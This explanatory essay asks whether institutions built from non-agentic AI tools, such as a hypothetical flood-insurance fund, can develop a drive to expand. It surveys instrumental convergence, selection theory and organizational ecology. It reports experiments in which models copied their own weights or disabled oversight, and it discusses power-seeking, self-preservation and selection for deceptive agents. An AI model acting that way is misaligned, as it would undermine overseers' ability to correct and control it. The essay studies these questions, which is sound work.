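# Can institutions built from non-agentic AI tools acquire a drive to expand?

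## What does an expansionary drive without an agent mean?

Tool AI refers to AI systems that return an output on request, such as a forecast, a ranking, a draft or a plan, and do not act to bring about goals of their own. Some researchers hope that advanced AI will be safer in this form than as agents, which hold a goal and choose actions to reach it. This hope is about single systems, but organizations connect many systems through budgets, performance measures and competition, and human organizations have a long reputation for growing past their original purpose. An institution has an expansionary drive if it tends to keep gaining resources or scope beyond what its stated task needs. It is an open question whether an institution built from tools could have such a drive when nobody and nothing inside it aims at growth.

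In a hypothetical example, a ministry runs several regional funds that insure farms against floods, and one of them has almost no staff. A forecasting model estimates how many policies people in the region would buy next year, and of what kinds. A pricing model estimates each policy's claims and calculates a premium to cover them. Another program turns the forecast into a funding bid on the ministry's template. The ministry then divides next year's budget among the funds in proportion to the number of policies each has sold. Nobody has told these programs to enlarge the fund, and none of them ranks a larger fund above a smaller one. Yet after some years the fund has insured every farm on the flood plain and begun to insure tractors and holiday cottages. What evidence would show that the fund as a whole tends towards growth, and has not simply happened to grow?

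### Tools, agents and structure

Researchers have not agreed on what separates a tool from an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, offers no definition and notes that none is widely accepted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes a tool, which carries out an instruction such as "send this email", from an agent, which pursues an outcome such as "increase customer satisfaction". It also treats agency as a matter of observable behaviour. On this view, a chess program has agency if it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, whether or not it wants to win.

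On that behavioural definition, the fund would become an agent as soon as it grew back after a cut, and "a drive without an agent" would be a contradiction. A self-restoring institution may deserve to count as an agent, but that needs an argument. A narrower definition, on which an agent is a system that represents a goal and chooses actions by their expected effect on that goal, leaves that question open. This is close to recent usage in computer science, where *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action dynamically.

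*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets out three testable conditions for agency. The system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat does not qualify because it reacts to the temperature without a model of how heating works, and it cannot adjust if the heating starts to work differently. It still restores a room's temperature, so a system can restore something without being an agent. Systems can also meet the conditions to different degrees, and the paper places a language model partway up the scale.

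Bengio and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful criterion for inspecting the parts of the fund in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that only estimates probabilities. In their account, agency depends on intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one state of the world to another, all else being equal. A classifier that learns only to fit its observations has no such preference, but one that artificially gives one class double weight does.

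The same check matters for the bid-writing program. If engineers trained it on how much money past bids had won, it would favour large grants over small ones, and part of the fund would then aim at growth. The example therefore assumes that they trained it only to match the template and the forecast, and that they trained the pricing model to predict claims, not to raise sales.

People can also turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers, and feeds back what happened. Bengio and colleagues describe this method, and AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* describes much the same one. In both versions, somebody writes the goal into the question. The fund also runs in a loop, because this year's sales shape next year's forecast, bid and budget, but nobody has written a goal of growth into it.

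The fund's structure closes its loop. Structure here means the rules, incentives, budget flows and competitive conditions that link the parts of an institution to each other and to its surroundings. An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles, rules and resources, such as a firm, an agency or a fund. People or software may fill the roles.

### What would count as a drive

Growth alone is weak evidence of a drive to expand, because a flood insurer ought to grow if floods become more common. The evidence has to begin with money or scope beyond what the stated task needs. The fund's task is to insure farms against floods, so insuring holiday cottages would go beyond it. This line will be harder to draw in real institutions, partly because the people who run them often get to restate the task.

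An excess could still be an accident, and one has to disturb the system to tell an accident from a tendency. This idea comes from Flint. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. The definition doesn't require a mind. Billiard balls in motion fail it, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A tree passes, because it keeps growing after someone lops off a branch or even cuts the trunk at its base, yet one cannot point to a part of the tree that does the optimizing. Agents can pass too, such as a robot with the goal of moving a ball.

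The fund could behave like the satellite or like the tree, depending on how many policies it sells per pound compared with the other funds, not on anyone's intentions. Suppose it holds 20% of the ministry's budget and sells exactly as many policies per pound as the others do. A one-off cut reduces its share to 16%. The next year it sells 16% of the policies, so the rule gives it 16% of the budget again, and its share stays there. If it instead sells 10% more policies per pound than the others, its share of sales is larger than its share of the budget every year. Its budget share rises from 16% to 17.3%, then 18.7%, then 20.2%, so within three years it has passed its old level and is still growing, without any program needing to treat the cut as a loss.

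Philosophers of biology use two similar marks, persistence (returning to a path after a disturbance) and plasticity (being able to find that path from different starting points). They disagree about what these marks prove. For example, *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges the theory that such behaviour in living things comes from external guidance. For institutions, the test can be more modest, detecting a tendency without settling whether the institution has a purpose in any richer sense.

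The remaining condition is that the tendency survives the replacement of any one part, where replacement means putting something new in the same role. If growth stops when the ministry switches to another vendor's forecasting model, the likely cause was a quirk of the old model, such as overestimating demand. Repealing the budget rule, by contrast, changes the institution's structure. If repeal ends the growth when swapping the models did not, that is good evidence that the drive comes from the structure.

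In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. He gives wars and economies as obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave input on the concept, says "agent-agnostic" fits when roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the outcome better than particular agents do.

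A drive can be agent-agnostic without being agentless. If every trader in a market wants money, replacing one with another changes very little. A drive is agentless only if no person, program or governing body in the system represents growth as a goal or plans for it. To establish that, an investigator has to examine how the parts work as well as swap them.

When people say that an agency or company "wants" to grow, they may be making any of three claims, each needing different evidence. By-product growth happens because conditions favour it for a while. Self-restoring growth resumes after a disturbance and passes the whole test above. Planned growth also requires that some part of the system represents growth and works towards it. The table applies these claims to the fund.

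| Claim | After a one-off budget cut | When the ministry stops counting cottage policies |
|---|---|---|
| By-product growth | The fund stays near its new size | Growth from cottages ends |
| Self-restoring growth | The fund climbs back | Growth stalls unless some other kind of policy happens to sell |
| Planned growth | Some part works to reverse the cut | Some part looks for a way round the change, for instance by relabelling the policies |

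The right-hand column adapts another of Flint's examples. Gravity returns a ball to the bottom of a valley unless a barrier on the slope stops it, whereas a robot whose goal is to get the ball there will lift it over the barrier. The difference is one of degree, because a structure with enough variety might get around many barriers without planning. An observer who sees only the growth could therefore easily mistake self-restoring growth for planned growth.

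### Instrumental convergence and its planner

AI researchers already have an account of why a machine might gather resources without being told to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the reasoning as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including resources and self-preservation. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that nobody needs to program that reason in.

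Omohundro expected these drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", but his argument depends on the system seeking a goal, so it covers the fund only if the fund seeks one. The argument requires an agent that has a final goal and compares its options by how far each would advance that goal. Extra money, or more time in operation, would give the agent better options later, so it chooses the action that secures the money or time.

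Later accounts keep this feature. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes instrumental objectives as by-products of rational decision-making in capable goal-seeking systems. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) surveys what it calls the "standard model", in which self-improvement means that a system redesigns itself to increase its expected utility.

The planner is easiest to see in the mathematics. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that moves through a decision tree towards one of a finite set of outcomes. A utility function *u* scores each outcome between 0 and 1, and the agent always takes the branch with the highest expected score. Tarsney draws *u* at random to represent ignorance of the agent's goals. He measures the agent's power at a branch *t* by the set *L*(*t*) of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes,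 that it could bring about from there.

If *L*(*t*₁) contains everything in *L*(*t*₂) and more, a random agent is more likely to choose *t*₁. If *L*(*t*₂) lies in the interior of *L*(*t*₁), the agent chooses *t*₁ with probability 1, because *t*₁ always includes a lottery slightly better than the best one in *t*₂.

One of Tarsney's assumptions matters a good deal for the fund. He gives zero probability to any *u* that scores every outcome the same, because such a system in effect has no final goals and does not seem to be a genuine agent. A forecasting model that does not rank the consequences of its forecasts is much like the case he excludes. If every outcome scores the same, every branch does too, and there is no reason to prefer a larger set of options.

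Tarsney finds only a "grain of truth" in the thesis, even for agents. Most real choices open some options and close others. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which branch a random agent is more likely to take for every way of drawing *u*. An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few good ones. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

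Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe, he argues, needs a stronger claim than either, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money, for example, would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank.

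Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that most reward functions, or ways of assigning rewards to states, favour keeping options open. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters. By the same count, most reward functions now favour entering. Either agents could easily be lured into such a network, or counting reward functions is a poor guide to what agents will do.

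Other critics dispute different steps of the argument. Sharadin (2024) argues that the available accounts of what it is to promote a goal undermine the thesis's alarming conclusions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Experiments have not settled the matter. *Institutional AI* cites a systematic review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking, but Miehling and colleagues list experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights or disabled an oversight mechanism that interfered with a goal, all in highly controlled, simulated settings.

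The modest claim that resources and survival help with a great many goals seems to have held up fairly well in this debate. The remaining dispute is about how far agents would go to get them. This matters very little for the insurance fund, because even the strongest version of the claim, if proved, would apply only to systems that compare futures and choose between them, and no part of the fund does this. The fund climbed from 16% back past 20% because of a budget rule and a 10% advantage in sales, so refuting the claim would not slow that climb.

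But the example assumed both that advantage and the rule that rewarded it. Nothing so far explains why an institution would gain such an advantage, or keep it once the ministry starts replacing parts. Can something other than planning supply both the advantage and the rule in real institutions, and so produce the same pattern that a planner would?

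## Can selection alone produce growth-seeking institutions?

Selection changes the make-up of a population because some variants survive, grow or spread more than others. It could explain how the flood-insurance fund got its advantage without anyone designing or even noticing it. Suppose the ministry's regional funds use slightly different pricing models. One fund will probably happen to sell more policies per pound than the rest, and a rule that ties budgets to sales will then enlarge it. Economists have argued about this kind of explanation since 1950, mostly over what other conditions it requires.

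### Alchian's argument

The classic statement comes from the American economist Armen Alchian. In the late 1940s he worked at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force. There he tested the formulas that contractors used to predict the cost of building aircraft, and found an average error of 25% for a run of 1,000 planes. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces Alchian's doubts about profit maximization partly to this work.

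Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that, under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible outcomes. One plan may have a higher average profit than another but also a wider spread, with larger possible gains and losses. It makes no sense to ask which plan "maximizes profit", because only one outcome from each range will happen and nobody can foresee which.

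He then turned from how firms choose to how the economy sorts them. Firms that make profits survive, whatever the reason for their success, and firms that make losses disappear. A survivor only has to do better than its actual rivals, not earn the highest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is jogging.

To isolate this sorting, Alchian temporarily removed all rationality, motivation and foresight from his model. In his first illustration, a plant beside a building grows towards the sunny side because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster and their feeding systems become stronger, not because the plant wants the sun. In his second, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although none of the drivers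 could. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the traffic shifts without any driver changing course, because some of the stranded cars can start again.

Another of his examples is closer to an automated firm. Wages rise, and every businessman in a survey reports that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs, so they are more likely to survive. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital therefore falls, even though no firm responded to the wage increase.

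Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how easily luck can look like selection. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If their heirs continued the game, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. A firm's age is therefore weak evidence of its quality unless we know how many firms started. Likewise, an institution that has grown for decades may just have been lucky and have no tendency to grow.

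Alchian then put some purpose back into the model, since he did not believe that real businessmen act at random. Firms imitate whatever seems to have worked for others, and because they imitate imperfectly, they sometimes innovate by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

Alchian's test is whether a firm makes a profit, so a firm that stays small and covers its costs passes. Selection will favour expansion only where expansion, or something that goes with it, helps a firm survive or gain on its rivals.

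### Traders without intelligence

Decades later, Gode and Sunder ran a computer experiment in the spirit of Alchian's random model, reported in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They replaced the human traders in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, with programs that made random bids and offers. Under what they called a budget constraint, no program could buy above its value for the good or sell below its cost. With this constraint, the market captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. They concluded that this efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

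If that is right, a market can do much of what economists usually credit to the people in it. But Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the restriction is better understood as individual rationality, the rule that a trader accepts only trades that leave it no worse off, and that it was not part of the market. An auctioneer has good reason to stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but Gode and Sunder's rule also required that she never have more money than the good is worth to her. To enforce that, the organizers would have to ask her what the good is worth to her, search her for extra cash and confiscate it. When Gode and Sunder removed the restriction, their random traders no longer reached efficient outcomes.

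Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices in these markets settle near equilibrium. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with the random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 in a model where traders learn a little from past offers.

Their objection doesn't show that the random programs are agents, because drawing a number below a ceiling doesn't involve comparing possible outcomes. But the ceiling rules out trades that would lose the program money, and an experimenter put it there. In an institution built from tools, the equivalent would be a line of code such as "never sell a policy below expected claims". An investigator who overlooks that line and attributes the result to the market has misidentified the cause.

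The experiment also measures efficiency, not growth. Traders receive fresh values and costs each period, so a trader that did well in one period has no larger part in the market in the next. A tendency can build up only if both the gains and whatever produced them carry over.

### The arithmetic of selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, states them in a form that applies outside biology. The members of a population differ (variation), later versions resemble earlier ones (retention, which includes copying), and different variants spread at different rates (differential fitness). Two equations describe what follows when all three hold. The replicator rule tracks the shares of the variants:

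*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *w̄*

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of all resources that firms of kind *i* hold now, and *x*ᵢ′ is their share one period later. Over that period, their resources multiply by the growth factor *w*ᵢ. The average growth factor, *w̄*, weights each kind by its current share. A kind gains share whenever it grows faster than this average.

The ministry's budget rule follows the same equation. For the fund after its cut, *x* is 0.16, and its 10% sales advantage makes *w* 1.1, compared with 1 for the rest. The average *w* is 1.016, and 0.16 × 1.1 / 1.016 gives the 17.3% that the fund received the next year.

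The Price equation, named after George Price, tracks the average of a trait instead:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

The trait of kind *i* is *z*ᵢ, and *z̄* is its mean across the population, weighted by resources. Δ means the change over one period. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between growth and the trait, which is positive if kinds with more of the trait grow faster. In the second term, Δ*z* is the change in a firm's own trait from one period to the next, and E is the average over all kinds, again weighted by their starting shares. The first term therefore measures sorting, and the second measures changes in the trait within firms, such as those caused by copying errors or deliberate revisions.

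Suppose two kinds of automated firm both earn 10% a period on their resources. Software in the first kind reinvests 20% of the earnings and pays out the rest, while software in the second reinvests 60%. The first kind therefore grows 2% a period and the second 6%. Neither program ever changes its reinvestment rate or ranks a larger firm above a smaller one.

The high and low reinvestors start with equal shares, so the mean reinvestment rate is 0.400 and the average growth factor is 1.04. Dividing the covariance, 0.004, by 1.04 gives a rise in the mean rate of 0.0038 in the first period, to about 0.404. The second term is zero because no firm has changed its rule. This small effect compounds. After 50 periods the high reinvestors' resources have multiplied by 18.4 and the low reinvestors' by 2.7, which leaves the high reinvestors with about 87% of the total.

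This sector meets part of the test for a drive. If a government confiscated half of the high reinvestors' resources at that point, their share would fall to about 77%, then return to 87% after 18 periods. Replacing any one firm with another that follows the same rule would change nothing. However, the tendency to return is a property of the population and results from the difference between the two rules. A single high reinvestor that loses half its resources keeps growing at 6% and never catches up with an identical firm that kept its resources. The equations don't determine whether any of this growth exceeds what the firms' tasks need.

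The replicator rule also describes only shares, not totals. The firms expand as a group because they earn money. The ministry's funds divide a fixed budget, so selection among them can enlarge one only by shrinking the others. And selection works only on variants that exist. If nobody had written a program that reinvests 60%, the sector would have kept growing at 2%.

### Two ways to break the result

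The example assumed that fast growth is safe. If a high reinvestor instead has a 4% chance of failing and losing everything in each period, perhaps because it has committed too much to new equipment, its expected growth factor is 0.96 × 1.06, or about 1.018. This is below its rival's 1.02, so selection now favours firms that reinvest less. The two growth factors are equal at a failure rate of about 3.8%, so a small change in the firms' environment can reverse the direction of selection even if their programs stay the same.

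An observer could easily miss the reversal. Only about 13% of the high reinvestors would survive 50 periods, but each survivor would be nearly seven times as large as a low reinvestor that started at the same size. The biggest firms in the sector would all be fast growers, and someone who studied only them would conclude that growing fast is an advantage. Borel's coin-tossing example illustrates the same mistake.

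The second way is to break the copying by having firms keep their resources but draw a new reinvestment rate at random each period, with equal chances of 20% and 60%. Sorting still raises the mean rate by 0.0038. But the high reinvestors then hold slightly more of the resources when the new rates are drawn, so slightly more resources switch from 60% to 20% than from 20% to 60%. This makes the second term of the Price equation −0.0038, and the mean falls back to 0.400. Individual firms can still become rich by drawing 60% several times in a row, but their wealth has no lasting connection with a particular rate.

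Selection can work without perfect copying, but even fairly rare errors weaken it. In one case in the table, each firm has a 10% chance per period of drawing a new rule. All the figures assume so many firms that chance averages out.

| Version of the example | High reinvestors' share after 50 periods | Mean reinvestment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe growth, rules kept | 87% | 0.55 |
| 4% risk of failure for high reinvestors | 47% | 0.39 |
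| 10% chance of a new random rule each period | 58% | 0.43 |
| New random rule every period | 50% | 0.40 |

Outside funding can also let institutions escape selection altogether. The economist Milton Friedman gave a stronger version of Alchian's argument in 1953, in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*. He wrote that firms whose behaviour happens to match profit maximization prosper and gain the resources to expand, while others lose resources and survive only if somebody adds more from outside. Friedman mentioned outside money as an exception, but many public agencies depend on it. If selection acts on these agencies at all, it acts through whoever decides their budgets, and it may not favour the most efficient.

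### What carries a rule forward

Alchian's argument depends more than it seems to on the assumption that his travellers stay on the roads they first picked. Real firms can behave well one year and badly the next. If a firm makes money from a lucky decision and then decides differently, the market has enlarged the firm without preserving the behaviour that earned the money, as in the random redraw.

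The economist Sidney Winter raised this kind of objection in his doctoral work, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Gojon (2023) notes that Winter faulted Alchian for not distinguishing actions from rules of action and for not analyzing how the process unfolds over time. Winter also doubted that competition would act quickly enough to eliminate firms that fail to maximize profit. Alchian had named imitation as his counterpart to heredity, but Levallois notes that he never made clear what inside a firm would keep its behaviour the same. Edith Penrose had criticized the biological analogy in 1952, and Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on it.

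He was partly right. Levallois argues that the theory is basically statistical and takes its logic from the physics of gases, where the random movements of molecules average out to a steady pressure. A firm that keeps following one rule needs no offspring or equivalent of DNA, and the firms in the worked example had neither. But they needed to keep their rules, and Alchian did not explain why a real firm would.

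In Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), firms follow organizational routines, which persist while markets select among the firms. A firm has certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time and sometimes searches for better ones, and the most profitable firms tend to drive others out of business. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) describe the book as applying variation, replication and selection to firms.

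Evidence for routines came from researchers at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, who observed large firms in the 1950s and 1960s. Winter (2016) recounts in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that they found operational choices about inputs, output and prices came mostly from standard operating procedures and local negotiation, not from weighing the alternatives case by case. Winter distinguishes the written procedure from the true routine, which is the pattern people actually repeat. Only the true routine affects profits, so a firm's manual is a poor guide to what selection acts on.

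Routines must also be stored somewhere. Winter points to an experiment by Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), which supports the idea that organizations store them in procedural memory, which holds a person's practised skills. Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2005 that talk of routines leaves out the individuals who carry them. Much of the later debate has been about how people's habits add up to firms' capabilities.

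An automated institution has less need of this link between people and firm. A reinvestment rule in software persists until someone edits the file, and a second institution can copy it exactly. Retention is therefore easier than in any human firm, but exact copying removes the imperfect imitation that Alchian relied on for new variants. They have to come from elsewhere, such as a model update, a different vendor or an engineer's change of settings. And if every fund adopts the best-selling pricing model, the model has spread as far as it can, but the fund that first used it has lost its advantage.

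In a later account of his thesis, Winter says he built simple models of an industry under selection and found that whether firms ended up as profit maximizers depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Similarly, selection can fill a sector with growth-prone institutions, provided that the rule for growth already exists, persists, and is an advantage in that setting even after counting the institutions that fail.

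### Selection among AI systems

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied the three conditions to AI, mainly to future systems. He expected developers to build many different systems, some of which would spread faster than others. New versions would resemble old ones even when developers trained them from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that have worked. He gave web browsers as an example of evolution without reproduction. Google's Chrome drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

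Hendrycks concluded from this that the most influential AI agents would probably be selfish, meaning that they would act in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense. A company might instruct its system never to break the law, while a rival tells its own only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options, so Hendrycks expected it to do better and others to adopt it. Such behaviour requires no selfish intent. He compared AI systems with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without planning to, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

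Hendrycks's definition could therefore cover a tool. A forecasting model that only appears useful may spread faster than one that is useful, and he lists the appearance of usefulness among the traits that selection might favour. But most of the danger in his account comes from agents that deceive people and seek power, so it supports the idea of a drive without an agent less than his general principle might suggest.

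The main reply, Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, accepts that AI development meets the three conditions but points out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many docile and obedient dogs. Blind selection tends to favour selfishness because it favours whatever reproduces, whereas the results of domestication depend on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich concede that a breeder may want aggression, as with fighting dogs, and that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

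Market competition is a harder case for them because it can produce results that no participant intended. They respond with the example of aviation, where airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, regulators set standards, and flying became much safer. They also note that markets are an impure case of Darwinian evolution because companies borrow freely from one another. They consider growth without clear reproduction, as in empires and human societies, another marginal case, and the two kinds of reinvesting firm also fall into this category.

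Boudry returned to the argument in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Three biologists and AI scholars had warned about "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and disputed his and Friederich's more reassuring view. Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that the journal has since published his commentary and a short reply from the three.

The comparison with breeding is less comforting for an institution made of tools than for a single AI system. Boudry and Friederich's argument relies on selectors who have some foresight and can remove a bad trait when they see it. The ministry's officials chose a budget rule that counts insurance policies because they wanted farmers to be insured, and they may never have considered what else the rule would favour. If they stop reviewing the results, the rule will keep enlarging whichever fund sells the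 most policies, even if that fund is insuring holiday cottages.

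## Do real populations of organizations select for growth?

Selection can spread a rule for growth only where organizations keep the rule and gain from it. Sociologists have gathered evidence on this since the 1970s in organizational ecology, which studies how social conditions affect the rates at which organizations appear, die and change. In *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, Singh and Lumsden (1990) summarize the field's classic claim that organizations change slowly, so a population changes mainly because some members die and new ones replace them. The field borrows models from population biology but doesn't treat firms as organisms.

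### Why selection might favour inertia

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the reasoning for this claim in 1984. Customers, investors and members favour organizations that are reliable (they deliver what they promised on time) and accountable (they can document how they used resources and reached decisions). Some people value reliability above efficiency. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) gives the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle and in June 1961 put on an extra aircraft for one person.

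An organization has to reproduce its structure from day to day to be reliable and accountable, and it does this through formal goals and standard routines. But these also make it hard to change, and members defend arrangements that protect their interests. Selection for reliability therefore favors organizations whose core features resist change, a property called structural inertia. Hannan and Freeman defined inertia as high when an organization reorganizes much more slowly than the conditions around it change.

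In the theory, an organization's core features are its stated goals, its forms of authority, its main technology and its broad marketing strategy, including the kinds of clients it serves. Other features, such as joint ventures, are peripheral and easier to change. The theory predicts that older and larger organizations will change their core less often, and that those that do change it will be more likely to fail, because the disruption makes them less reliable.

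None of this predicts a drive to expand. Holiday-cottage owners would be a new kind of client for the flood-insurance fund, so an inert fund would be slow to take them on. Inertia does help explain why a real firm would keep its rules, a question Alchian left open. But it would preserve a rule for staying small just as well as a rule for growing.

Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) formalized the argument in *The evolution of inertia*. Their main theorem is that median inertia rises over time in a closed population, which is one that no new organizations enter. Suppose that 60 of 100 firms reorganize readily and a tenth of them die each year, while the other 40 rarely reorganize and a twentieth of them die each year. After eight years, about 26 of the flexible firms and 27 of the inert ones remain. The median firm is now inert, although no firm has become more rigid and none has grown.

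In further theorems, this selection is stronger when an organization's parts depend more heavily on one another (intricacy) and when people are less able to foresee those connections (structural opacity). It is weaker when the organization's culture rules out more arrangements, which is roughly what "cultural asperity" means. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited II* (2002), by the same three researchers, had argued that complexity and opacity lead people to underestimate how long a reorganization will take and what it will cost, so they begin changes that do harm. All these results are deduced from the premise that reorganizing is dangerous, which needs its own evidence.

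### Crowding

Ecologists also study how the number of organizations in a population, called its density, affects the population's later development. Hannan proposed in 1986 that an unfamiliar kind of organization gains legitimacy as its numbers rise, which encourages people to found more of them. Beyond some point, competition for the same resources outweighs this effect, and foundings decline. A simple version of the model is

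*r* = exp(*aN* + *bN*²)

where *N* is the density and *r* is the founding rate relative to its level when *N* is zero. If *a* is positive and *b* is negative, the rate rises until *N* reaches −*a*/2*b* and then falls. For failures the signs reverse, so the death rate first falls and then rises. Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence for the pattern in foundings to be strong.

Crowding limits how many organizations an industry can hold, but the largest can still keep growing. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, studied the US car industry, where the number of producers peaked at 345. The four largest firms generally had a higher share of output when there were fewer producers.

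### Airlines and carmakers

Kelly and Amburgey tested the inertia argument using data on 136 US airlines from 1962 to 1985. The airlines' environment changed unusually abruptly in October 1978, when the federal government stopped controlling fares and entry to the industry. Kelly and Amburgey tracked four kinds of core change: expanding from one product (passengers, mail, parcels or heavy freight) to more than one, cutting back to one, diversifying by acquiring other businesses, and selling such businesses off.

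The results mostly went against the theory. Kelly and Amburgey had expected more core changes after deregulation, but airlines became less likely to diversify or sell off businesses, and their product changes did not increase. One could call this unresponsiveness inertia, and Kelly and Amburgey suggest broadening the concept to include organizations that continue past trends when conditions change. Older airlines were less likely to make two of the four types of change studied, and larger airlines were less likely to make only one. More seriously for the theory, none of the four types had a significant effect on failure. But with 62 failures and 89 changes in the data, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did not cover some important changes, such as the move to hub-and-spoke routes.

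The best predictor of change was past change of the same kind. Airlines that had diversified tended to diversify again, and airlines that had sold off businesses tended to sell more, so the pattern did not favor expansion over contraction. Some airlines may have had managers who liked a particular kind of deal, in which case the first deal did not cause the next.

Carmakers fitted the theory better. Dobrev and colleagues collected data on 2,197 US producers from 1885 to 1981 and counted any shift in the midpoint of a firm's range of engine power as a core change. Among firms making between six and roughly a million cars a year, such a shift raised the rate at which they disbanded or left the industry. The effect was largest at about 2,600 cars a year, where a shift multiplied the rate by 1.7. Having a wide range of engines reduced this risk.

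Carmakers showed momentum too. A firm that had moved 17 times was about twice as likely to move again as one that had never moved, and more than four times as likely in years when the market leaders' position was stable. Dobrev and colleagues interpret this as a trap in which firms repeat what they know how to do even when conditions give them little reason to.

Earlier studies also had mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey cite research on voluntary organizations in which two of four core changes raised the risk of failure, and research on Californian savings and loan associations in which three of eight did. Changing the core seems to be dangerous only in some settings, so selection probably favours inertia less consistently than the theorem suggests.

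### Does size protect?

Selection could favour growth more directly if large organizations lived longer because of their size. Larger airlines failed less often. Among carmakers that had been in the industry for less than seven years, the estimates imply that a firm making twice as many cars had an exit rate about 12% lower, other things being equal. For producers of more than 50 cars a year, the exit rate also rose with the number and size of larger rivals. Such a producer would therefore have become more likely to exit if it stayed the same size while its rivals grew.

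*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by the sociologist William Barnett in which institutional advantages shield large organizations from selection, so they can survive as weak competitors, while small organizations have to compete well to last. Barnett's data matched the model's prediction that large survivors would be weaker competitors.

A much broader sample provides more limited evidence. Anyadike-Danes and Hart (2018), in *All grown up?*, followed 239,000 private-sector UK firms that took on their first employee in 1998. By 2013 about 90% of them had died, which in this study means they had no employees left or had disappeared, sometimes through a merger.

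Firms that grew out of the smallest size band had a much lower death rate. Among firms that started with fewer than five employees, 4.7% of those with five to nine employees at age 14 died in the following year, compared with about 10% of those that still had fewer than five. Firms that had started larger and then shrunk below five had about the same risk of dying as firms that had always been that small.

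But among firms with at least five employees, death rates hardly varied with size. A firm that grew from two employees to six became much safer, but one that then grew to 20 became only a little safer still. Size may not explain even the first difference, because a firm with healthy sales will tend both to hire more people and to last longer.

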